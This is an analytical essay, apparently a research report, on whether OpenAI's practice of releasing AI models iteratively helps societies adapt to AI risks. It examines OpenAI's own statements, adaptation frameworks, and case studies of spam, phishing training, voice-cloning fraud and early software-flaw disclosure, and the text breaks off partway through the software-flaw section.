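# Does Iterative Public Deployment Help Societies Adapt to AI Risks?

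## The claim that public release helps society adapt

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems to the public and learning from the use of each before releasing the next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is its most prominent advocate and presents it as both a safety measure and a way to spread the benefits of AI. Advocates argue that people prepare badly for a technology they have never used. If people use weaker versions early, they can find out what goes wrong and change their habits and rules while mistakes still do less harm. A developer that kept its systems private until they were very powerful would leave everyone else to adjust all at once.

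Adaptation here means changes in behaviour, rules, tools or institutions that reduce the harm a capability does without changing the capability itself. Examples include a spam filter and a bank's decision to stop treating a customer's voice as proof of identity. Resilience is broader and means a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm.

The argument matters in practice because release is hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If early release helps societies learn to protect themselves, delaying it sacrifices some safety. Otherwise, early release exposes people to harm without the benefit its advocates expect.

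### How OpenAI has put the case

OpenAI made an early version of this claim in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to deploy increasingly powerful systems and gain experience running them in the real world, because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It argued that gradual change would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Society and AI could "co-evolve" while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI also argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning without real-world experience very difficult. It therefore preferred rapid feedback and correction to a plan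 that had to be right the first time.

Two years later, OpenAI tied the practice to a view of how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, contrasts two views. In a discontinuous world, AGI arrives in a single leap from toy problems to world-changing systems, and the only way to prepare is to practice by treating today's models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI reasoned this way when it first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. In a continuous world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now holds the continuous view and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". But if capabilities can jump between releases, lessons from the earlier system may not carry over, and OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier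 models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI cites history as evidence that societies adapt. *AI progress and recommendations*, which it published in November 2025, uses the example of cybersecurity. It argues that an entire field grew up around the internet, with encryption, standards, monitoring and emergency response teams, and that this field, rather than any single policy or company, brought the risk down "to a level society could live with". OpenAI wants a similar "AI resilience ecosystem". In *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba uses older examples. He writes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while resilience to AI has to develop in years. He offers the comparison as a reason to build defences alongside the technology, but it also weakens the precedents,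 since they show only that societies adapted eventually, with far more time.

Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, made a related argument in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a February 2026 issue of its newsletter, The Prompt. She wrote that governments that wait for certainty may be ceding "adaptation time" to competitors who learn by doing. She was concerned with "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and how institutions use them. She argued that when such a gap closes quickly, strategic balances can shift faster than planners expect.

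Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter about the harms, telling Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits and of people's agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). According to Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, Altman would refuse a trade that guaranteed no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expects the good that people do with AI to be "orders of magnitude" greater. He made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. His argument is that the benefits outweigh the harms, which could hold even if nobody adapted. It is relevant to adaptation because OpenAI's case for release never promised that there would be no victims, so their existence does not refute it.

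### The limits OpenAI sets

OpenAI has attached conditions to iterative deployment from the start. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for instance because releases empowered malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race. Its March 2025 principles give more specific alternatives. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might deploy it only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself.

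By November 2025 OpenAI was also limiting how far it applied the historical argument. It described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and society will have a chance to adapt with the usual tools of public policy. In the second, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, develops and spreads at unprecedented speed. OpenAI accepted that society might then struggle to adapt in the "normal way", and that ordinary regulation might not achieve much. It wanted a resilience ecosystem in both cases. But the cybersecurity precedent fits the first view, and supports public release much less if the second is right.

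Some of these conditions took effect in 2026. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models in June, it repeated its belief in broad access but, at the US government's request, began by giving access to a small group of trusted partners (quoted in Willison, 2026). In August, OpenAI told readers of The Prompt that it was slowing some of its most advanced training runs to let work on safeguards catch up. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would slow or stop developing or deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. He also warned that capabilities might outpace the institutions responsible for governing them.

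In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the furthest-reaching limits, which would restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. The education writer Stephen Downes read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). The text does not require so harsh a reading, but without a first threshold nobody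 can yet tell which releases the proposal would stop.

### Three claims that often run together

OpenAI's statements combine at least three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One version of the claim is that developers learn from release. A company that watches people use its product finds faults and misuse that its laboratory tests missed, and fixes them. Better refusals or a new monitoring system would be evidence for this. Such fixes protect people only from that company's product, not from a rival's model or an open-weight model whose safeguards a user has removed.

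Another claim, about societal adaptation, is that schools, courts, banks, hospitals, legislatures and private individuals learn to protect themselves from a capability, whoever supplies it. Zaremba drew the distinction in an interview with Heath (2026), *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, when he said that even if OpenAI made the safest models available, that would not solve the problem of lost jobs.

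The remaining claim is that small steps are safer than one large jump. This is partly independent of learning, since a small step may do less damage than a large one even if nobody learns from it. But a series of small steps may still overwhelm people if they come quickly enough. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply to the March 2025 principles, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that AI progress might look continuous but argued that important phase changes, where old precautions stop working, can still occur between models. He added that anyone who waits for observed impacts before responding to exponential growth will respond too late.

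The claims should be kept separate because success on one does not prove another. If a developer fixes a fault after public complaints, that is good evidence of developer learning but little evidence about whether the public could cope with the same fault elsewhere. The nine cases examined here mainly concern societal adaptation. Four are older or continuing information threats: spam and phishing, software flaws, election manipulation and sexual deepfakes. Four are episodes from the release of AI models: GPT-2, ChatGPT's arrival in schools, chatbots used by people in distress, and defenders' early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The ninth is the set of experiments on whether exposure teaches people to recognise AI-made content.

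### From exposure to less harm

Public release can make a society safer by this route only if five things happen in order: people encounter the capability, somebody notices the harm it does, somebody builds a defence, the defence spreads to the people at risk, and the harm falls.

Exposure to AI can fail to prepare people for its risks because the people who use a system are often not the people it harms. An office worker who drafts letters with a chatbot gets little practice in spotting fraudulent letters written with one. Everyday use may also reveal little of what a system can do. OpenAI itself called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense", which counts against the argument that use keeps the public informed.

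To notice a harm from AI, victims or investigators must see it and trace it to its cause. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is harder for AI than for smoking or climate change, because AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse. A company that loses money to a deceptive email may never find out whether a person or a model wrote it. Slow harms, such as a loss of skill or trust, are even harder to spot.

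People who recognise a harm may still have no workable defence against it. Sometimes the defence depends on an invention that nobody has made yet, as protection in car crashes once depended on the airbag. Sometimes a defence exists but would block so much legitimate use that people reject it. In other cases, the only organisation able to build the defence has no reason to pay for it.

Spreading a defence is a separate problem from inventing it. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known defences stay unused: the relevant groups do not share an understanding of what to do, institutions lack the money or skill to do it, and countries fail to coordinate. Measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. A large bank may adopt a new safeguard years before a small charity does, so even when the first defence appears early, those with the fewest resources may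 wait much longer for protection.

Even a widespread defence may not reduce harm. Attackers can change their methods, attacks can increase enough to offset the share the defence stops, or a stronger model can make the defence obsolete. Some lasting damage also occurs before any defence arrives.

Each step depends on the one before it, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. As an illustration, if each step had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous one had, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Evidence that people noticed a harm, or that a legislature passed a law, therefore does not establish that release made anyone safer.

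### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues' account of adaptation begins with how AI causes harm. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users, a user does something potentially harmful with it, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider impact. In their running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive emails tailored to one recipient. The initial harm occurs if a message fools an employee and the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider impact might be the sale of weapons secrets to a hostile state.

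Policymakers can act at any point on this path. Capability-modifying interventions change what developers build or who gets access to it. Adaptation comes later and reduces harm through avoidance, defence or remedy, without changing the capability or its spread. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more expensive, for example by keeping staff contact details away from criminals. Defence makes the use less likely to succeed, through training or tools that flag suspicious messages. Remedy limits the damage afterwards.

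Under this scheme, neither a developer's repair of its own model nor staged release, in which a system is released in steps with pauses between them, counts as adaptation. The paper recommends staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, but others still have to do the adapting.

They then describe a cycle that a society has to keep repeating:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
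2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the chosen responses in place and measure whether they work.

In their narrower sense, resilience is the capacity to carry out this cycle. Measurement leads back to assessment, because an organisation that has introduced a defence needs to know whether to extend it, change it or drop it. The authors stress that adaptation seldom happens on its own. Pedestrian deaths in Britain, for example, fell partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians became more careful.

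The cycle can begin before any release. Information about a risk can come from registers of large training runs, tests of a finished model that the public cannot yet use, records of how people use a released system, and reports of incidents. Only the last two require use outside the laboratory, and a limited release can supply some of both. The paper's main reason for urging adaptation also differs from OpenAI's. It predicts that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever any one company decides, because matching a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. This argument for preparing society does not by itself support spreading AI sooner.

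### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, starts from the same fall in costs. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years, so attempts to keep it from bad actors indefinitely would become more invasive and less effective over time. Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

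Preparation doesn't have to involve AI. Toner's examples, which she offers only as a sketch, include teaching the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure about coming threats, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment against an outbreak. A society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability for a while, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner so that preparation starts earlier.

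The buffer and iterative deployment both aim at adaptation, but defenders use a buffer to prepare before a capability is widely available, while much of the learning from public release comes afterwards, from what users and attackers do. Releasing an open-weight model ends the buffer for whatever that model can do. A model available only through a company's servers is an intermediate case. The company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the service, but anyone who gets around its safeguards already has the capability. Defender-first access, which gives a model to those who protect systems or people before the public gets it, comes closest to using the buffer deliberately. Brockman calls a similar opportunity a "defenders window", a phrase Lehane repeated in September 2026.

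Toner acknowledged that this might not be enough. The buffer may be too short, the necessary changes may be too hard to make, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking. She also limited the argument to misuse by people. She was much less hopeful that adaptation would help against an AI takeover because, she wrote, societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Altman made a similar exception for a serious loss of control.

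### Five dates for every case

To compare cases as unlike as email fraud and school essays, it helps to look for the same five dates in each.

| Date | What counts |
|---|---|
| Public availability | Members of the public can first use the capability without special permission |
| First documented harm | The earliest reliable record of harm to identifiable people or organisations |
| First dedicated defence | The first law, tool or rule that somebody made for this harm in particular |
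| Defence reaching most of those exposed | More than half of the people at risk have working protection |
| Measured fall in harm | A consistent measure first shows less harm than before |

The response lag is the time from the first documented harm to the first dedicated defence. The coverage lag is the time from that defence to the point where it protects most of the people exposed. Suppose a newspaper reports the first victim of a new tool, a law against the misuse takes effect two years later, and the law takes three more years to protect most people at risk. The response lag is two years and the coverage lag is three, so most people at risk are unprotected for five years. A developer that releases a new model every six months would release ten in that time. On this schedule, making each release a small step helps only to a limited extent, because later models arrive before the defence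 against the first.

The date of the first documented harm depends on who was looking, so the response to a neglected harm can look faster than it was because the record begins late. When people build a defence in anticipation of a harm, the lag is negative, which is a sign of foresight. Reports of harm can fall because victims have given up reporting. Where nobody has measured the harm consistently, the last date stays blank because it is unknown whether the harm fell.

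### What warning alone might have achieved

Even a complete set of dates would not show that release caused the adaptation. If a law passes two years after a product launch, legislators may have been responding to people harmed in the meantime. They may equally have been responding to research that predated the launch, or to a different company's product. A fair test must therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if defenders had been warned but the public had not received the system.

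Such warnings do sometimes lead to action. Bernardi and colleagues cite two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattacks because they expected AI tools that find software flaws. Toner pointed to trials in which AI companies measure how far their models help people make biological weapons. In her reading, the results had already forecast one risk, novices making known pathogens, clearly enough to start work on defences without waiting for incidents.

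Warnings can also go unheeded. Decades passed between the evidence on smoking and effective measures against it, which suggests that knowing about a danger is often not enough to make institutions act. Direct experience may persuade people whom a technical report would not. Release also yields information that tests cannot, because users do things that testers never thought of. How release compares with the alternatives in each case depends on whether defenders began work before the public had access, whether they cited actual incidents or earlier demonstrations when they acted, and how they had responded to previous warnings. It also depends on whether a rival would have released a similar system anyway, in which case one developer's restraint would have delayed public access only until the rival's launch.

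An estimate of how much public release helps should also subtract the harm it causes. For example, if release leads to a defence two years earlier, the net benefit is the harm that the earlier defence prevents minus any harm the release adds before people are protected.

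## Spam, phishing and cloned voices

Bulk email was one of the first harms of the public internet, and the response to it has lasted long enough to fill in most of the five dates. It is also a useful comparison for AI-enabled fraud, because three decades of exposure produced good protection against ordinary spam but much weaker protection against messages written to deceive a particular person.

### How email providers contained spam

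An extra email costs almost nothing to send, so a spammer can profit even if hardly anyone buys. Recipients and their email providers bear most of the cost, in lost time and filtering. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised earned about $200 million worldwide. That is a loss of about $100 for every dollar earned, and the ratio would be higher if it included losses outside the United States. The estimate was more conservative than the $50 billion others often cited, and the paper noted that the cost would have been much higher if firms had not already invested in anti-spam technology. A technology that makes messages cheaper to send can therefore do a lot of damage even when the people abusing it make little money.

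Bulk commercial email became a nuisance in the mid-1990s, as the public came online, and internet companies were the first to respond. By 1996 AOL, then a leading American provider, was blocking mail from a prolific bulk sender, and network administrators soon began sharing lists of addresses that sent spam. Congress did not pass the CAN-SPAM Act until December 2003. By then, according to the Act's findings, unsolicited commercial messages made up more than half of all email, up from about 7 per cent in 2001. The Act banned false headers and misleading subject lines and required senders to offer a way to opt out, but it left unsolicited advertising legal.

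Spam kept growing, but its share of email fell. The security company Kaspersky put that share at about 85 per cent in 2009, 67 per cent in 2014 and 47 per cent in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide to harm, since they measure what spammers sent and much of it never reached an inbox. The share also falls when legitimate email grows, or when police and companies shut down the networks of hijacked computers that send spam.

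Filters had more effect on what readers saw. Early filters used handwritten rules, such as blocking any message with a certain phrase, and spammers evaded them by changing the phrase. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham proposed a statistical method in his essay "A Plan for Spam". A program counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a message containing that word is spam. If a word appears in 20 per cent of spam and 0.5 per cent of legitimate mail, and the two kinds are equally common, that probability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.005), or about 98 per cent. The program combines the evidence from many words, and when spammers change their vocabulary it recalculates from new examples.

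Such filters need large collections of real messages. Brunton (2013) recounts in his history *Spam* that some researchers used the internal emails of Enron, the energy company. Large providers later had a better supply, because every user who marked a message as spam gave them another example. Exposure to spam improved the defences mostly through these providers, which could use one person's report to help protect millions of others who had never seen the message.

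Filters judge a message by its content and origin. A separate weakness was that the original email system let anyone put any address in the sender line. Engineers developed three checks for this:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework): the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail): the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which shows the receiver which domain signed the message and whether anyone altered it on the way.
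- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance): the domain owner publishes instructions for handling messages whose visible sender address does not match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM.

All three were available by 2012, but many senders did not use them until the largest email providers insisted. Google first required some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75 per cent. From February 2024 Gmail and Yahoo also required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines bulk senders as those sending at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Although Google could simply refuse the mail, it gave senders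 well over a year to adjust. It put off enforcing some of these requirements until at least June 2024 and began a stricter phase, with permanent rejections, only in November 2025.

The rules changed what senders did. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a post by a company that sells email authentication, reports Google's count of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65 per cent. Valimail itself saw 2.5 million domains newly publish authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of that year. These numbers measure compliance, but criminals can comply too, by registering a domain and authenticating mail from it. Gmail also accepts a DMARC policy of "none", with which a domain's owner asks receivers to do nothing about messages that fail.

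Users reported 35 per cent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, and this figure comes closer to measuring harm. Google credited the security features it had launched over the previous year but did not separate out the effect of the sender rules. Some of the drop could also be because the remaining scams were harder to spot.

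In 2023 Gmail blocked more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day, according to Google's figures in SiliconANGLE (2023). At that rate, up to about 15 million a day could still get through. Advertisements that get through do little harm because most people ignore them, but a message that appears to come from the recipient's employer is more dangerous.

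### Phishing and the limits of training

Phishers try to get money, passwords or access to a computer by posing as a person or organisation the recipient trusts. Providers filter out many phishing messages along with other spam, but one convincing message can let an attacker into a company. Many employers therefore train their staff to spot the ones that get through.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The centre randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of about 3,950. Over eight months in 2023, it sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails. Employees failed if they clicked on the link. In the control group, those who clicked saw an error page that did not mention phishing. In the other four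 groups, they saw training material, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, or 17 fewer clicks for every thousand emails. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the emails, the odds of failing were 9.5 per cent lower with training (odds ratio 0.905, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The effect is unlikely to be chance, but the choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while almost 31 per cent clicked on one about a new vacation policy. The share of employees who had clicked on at least one link rose from about 10 per cent after the first month to 56 per cent by the end, including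 hundreds who avoided seven simulated attacks and then fell for the eighth.

The centre also required all employees to take a security course every year. Those who had recently finished it were about as likely to fail as those who had taken it many months earlier.

Lack of attention explains part of this. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail later than people who received one but didn't finish it, although they may already have been more careful. Among people given pages to read, each additional completed session was associated with an 18.5 per cent higher likelihood of failing. This may be because only people who kept clicking could complete several sessions. Earlier laboratory studies had found larger benefits, but their volunteers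 often spent minutes on the material. The nearest precedent in a real workplace, a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees by Lain and colleagues, found no benefit and some evidence of harm.

The trial is discouraging but indirect evidence on whether exposure teaches people. Every group received the same kinds of simulated attack, so the 1.7 points measure only what instruction added, and the effect of exposure alone remains unknown. Still, nearly a third of the participants clicked on the most effective message, even though they had probably used email for years and their organisation warned them about phishing every year. If a lesson delivered seconds after a mistake achieves so little, casual use of a chatbot is unlikely to do much to prepare people for fraud. People who lose real money may well learn more than people who click on a harmless link, but only after the fraud has harmed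 them.

The trial covered one organisation and counted clicks rather than stolen passwords. It also did not measure whether training made staff report attacks faster, which could protect their colleagues. Ho and colleagues still concluded that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to buy technical protection. Password managers, which can fill in a password only on the correct website, and hardware security keys, which add a physical device to the login, do not depend on the user noticing that a message looks wrong.

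### Cloned voices

A voice-cloning program generates new speech in a person's voice from a recording of them speaking, sometimes only a few seconds long. Early tools appeared around 2017, and in January 2023 the company ElevenLabs opened a cheap service that needed no technical skill.

The first widely reported fraud came between those dates, in March 2019, when the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from a man who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer attributed the voice to AI software. Investigators found no suspects, so the attribution rests largely on how the call sounded. Criminals later used the technique on families, pretending to be a child or grandchild who had been in an accident or needed bail.

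American regulators began with a warning in March 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, told families that scammers were using cloned voices to fake emergencies. That November, it announced a prize competition for ways to counter voice cloning scams. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, ruled that existing restrictions on robocalls applied to AI-generated voices, a few weeks after a robocall imitating President Biden reached voters before the New Hampshire primary. The ruling makes it easier to pursue companies that place such calls in bulk, but it does little to deter a criminal who phones one family and is already committing fraud.

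Large American phone companies have also had to authenticate calling numbers since 2021, much as SPF and DKIM authenticate a domain. This can expose a false number, but it doesn't identify the speaker. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of scam payments, whether or not the scammer used AI, which gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious transfers. American customers who authorised a payment themselves generally have no right to reimbursement. In September 2025 the American Bankers Association's foundation and the FBI published an infographic on how to spot deepfake scams, which again relies on customers to detect the fraud.

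Institutions can be slow to adapt to voice cloning, even after a developer's warning and years of public access to the technology. When OpenAI previewed its voice-cloning system, Voice Engine, in March 2024, it restricted access to a small group of partners and urged banks to stop using voices to authenticate customers. In July 2025, Sam Altman was still warning that some financial institutions accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, a check that cloning had made unsafe. By then, rival services had been open to the public for more than two years.

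#### What the loss figures can show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains the agency's first count of AI-related complaints. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to online crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, and "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, for just over $5 million. Cloned voices are also used in investment scams and fake payment requests to businesses, but the FBI does not publish a separate total for voice cloning.

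Older people lost the most. The figures below cover all online crime that people reported to the FBI in 2025. The averages are rounded.

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
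| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

The gap is wider for AI-related crime, where people aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of complaints but suffered 39 per cent of the losses, or $352 million. They lost about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. Older people often have more savings to lose, so their larger losses don't necessarily mean they are easier to fool. FTC data on all kinds of fraud show that adults aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion in 2024, roughly four times as much as in 2020.

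It is hard to tell how many of these crimes depended on AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence. A victim who never suspected that a voice was synthetic would not mention AI, and the FBI believes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. The count could also be too high, because the definition could include someone who bought shares in a fake AI company from a human salesman. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. The types in the FBI's table add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, which leaves nearly 9,000 AI-related complaints and about $95 million unaccounted for.

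These figures do not yet show whether losses to cloned voices have risen or fallen, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. Losses in the broader categories rose. Confidence and romance scams, which include fake calls from grandchildren, took $653 million in 2023, $672 million in 2024 and $929 million in 2025. In 2025, losses to people impersonating government officials nearly doubled to $798 million, and total losses among people aged 60 and over rose by 59 per cent. These increases cannot be attributed to voice cloning, because more victims may be coming forward and most of these scams work without AI. But any protection people gained from three years of easy public access to the technology was too small to bring losses in these categories down.

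### Why a few companies could stop spam but not fraud

The simplest explanation for the difference is that defences worked where a few intermediaries could act for everyone, and failed where each person had to judge for themselves. In the case of spam, when Google and Yahoo changed their rules, the owners of millions of domains changed their settings, and recipients didn't have to do anything. Phishing training, however, relied on nearly 20,000 people making the right decision every month.

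Yet phone companies and banks are intermediaries too, and scams still pass through them. Unlike them, an email provider can examine the whole message, compare it with millions of others, and move anything doubtful to a spam folder where the user can still find it. A phone company does not normally listen to calls, and blocking a real call from a relative in hospital would be a serious mistake. A bank sees the payment but not the conversation that led to it. Some of the money also moves outside ordinary banking. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse.

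Business email compromise is a harder test because it goes through the same providers that succeeded against spam. Criminals hack or imitate a business account and ask for a payment. By the FBI's count, this fraud cost victims $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025, with no lasting fall even as the new sender rules took effect. The messages are hard to filter because they are few, may come from a real account that passes every authentication check, and can look like ordinary invoices.

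A better explanation is that intermediaries protect people when they can distinguish an attack from normal traffic using what they already see, and can block it without doing much damage. Bulk spam met both conditions because it was repetitive. AI could make attacks harder to filter. The FBI describes investment scammers who use it to generate thousands of conversations that look different for each victim, which leaves filters fewer repeated patterns to detect.

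People can also protect themselves without judging whether a voice is real. Since December 2024 the FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word to confirm a caller's identity. This could defeat even a perfect imitation, but each household has to adopt it separately, whereas Google introduced its sender rules for everyone.

### The dates for spam and for cloned voices

| Date | Spam | Cloned voices in fraud |
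|---|---|---|
| Public availability | Mid-1990s, as the public came online | About 2017 for early tools; January 2023 for a cheap, easy service |
| First documented harm | Mid-1990s | March 2019 |
| First dedicated defence | By 1996, when AOL blocked a bulk sender | February 2024, when the FCC ruled on robocalls |
| Defence reaching most of those exposed | About the mid-2000s, as large providers filtered mail by default | Not yet |
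| Measured fall in harm | After 2009 by spam's share of email; late 2024 by scam reports from Gmail users | Unknown |

The response to spam began within a couple of years, but most users didn't have good protection until about a decade later, in the mid-2000s. That date is an estimate, and people whose mail ran through small or badly managed servers waited longer. The response to cloned voices took almost five years if the FCC's ruling counts as the first defence, and less if commercial detectors count. But companies sold those detectors mainly to call centres and banks, where they didn't protect a grandparent answering the phone at home.

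Spam supports the case for learning from exposure, because defenders could not have built their filters without examples of real attacks. But no developer chose when to release email, so we can't compare what happened with a slower launch. The record on cloned voices gives less support. The FTC was warning families within weeks of ElevenLabs' launch, four years after the British fraud, and the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI-generated calls before the New Hampshire robocall. That incident probably sped up the FCC's ruling, but the ruling covers robocalls, while most of the AI-related losses that Americans reported in 2025 came from investment scams.

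## Software flaws and the growth of cybersecurity

OpenAI and others who argue that societies adapt to risky technology cite cybersecurity more than any other precedent. It is a favourable case because a software company can write one repair, called a patch, and send it to every customer over the internet. Like the email providers that contained spam, the company can protect millions of people who never learn that anything was wrong. But patching this way took well over a decade to become normal, and hospitals and other organisations with old equipment still wait much longer than most for patches.

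### From the first worm to automatic updates

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening it. It got in through flaws in common Unix programs and by guessing weak passwords. Morris apparently meant no damage, but the worm infected the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Within weeks, the US military's research agency, DARPA, funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) to collect reports of attacks and flaws and send out advice.

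One of these weaknesses was already well known. In 1979 Morris's father, also called Robert, and Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, published a paper on how easily attackers could guess Unix passwords. Users kept choosing weak ones, and only an actual outbreak led to the creation of a response team.

CERT/CC reported flaws to vendors privately and kept the details secret until a patch was ready. Many researchers complained that this let vendors leave flaws unfixed. From 1993 they published flaws, sometimes with working attack code, on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, believed that vendors would act only under public pressure, while opponents said it helped criminals. In 2000 CERT/CC moved closer to the researchers' position and began publishing most flaws after 45 days, whether or not the vendor had fixed them.

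Microsoft opposed full disclosure, and its products were the main target. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 servers in less than fourteen hours, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. That autumn a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, accused researchers who published attack code of "information anarchy". But in January 2002 Bill Gates told his staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company suspended most work on Windows for about two months while developers trained in security and searched old code for flaws. In October 2003, after two more large worms, Microsoft began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them. A big update to Windows XP in August 2004 turned on a firewall, which blocks unrequested connections, and pressed users to accept automatic updates.

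Companies also started to pay for reports of flaws. In 1995, Netscape offered an early "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a flaw privately. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) reports that security firms' reward programmes paid up to $10,000 and accounted for a tenth of the flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007. A researcher who sold a flaw to a confidential client could get as much as $250,000.

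### What happens when someone publishes a flaw

Publishing a software flaw resembles releasing an AI model to the public, because both give attackers a capability in the hope that defenders will respond faster. Economists and security researchers have measured how publishing flaws affects attackers and defenders.

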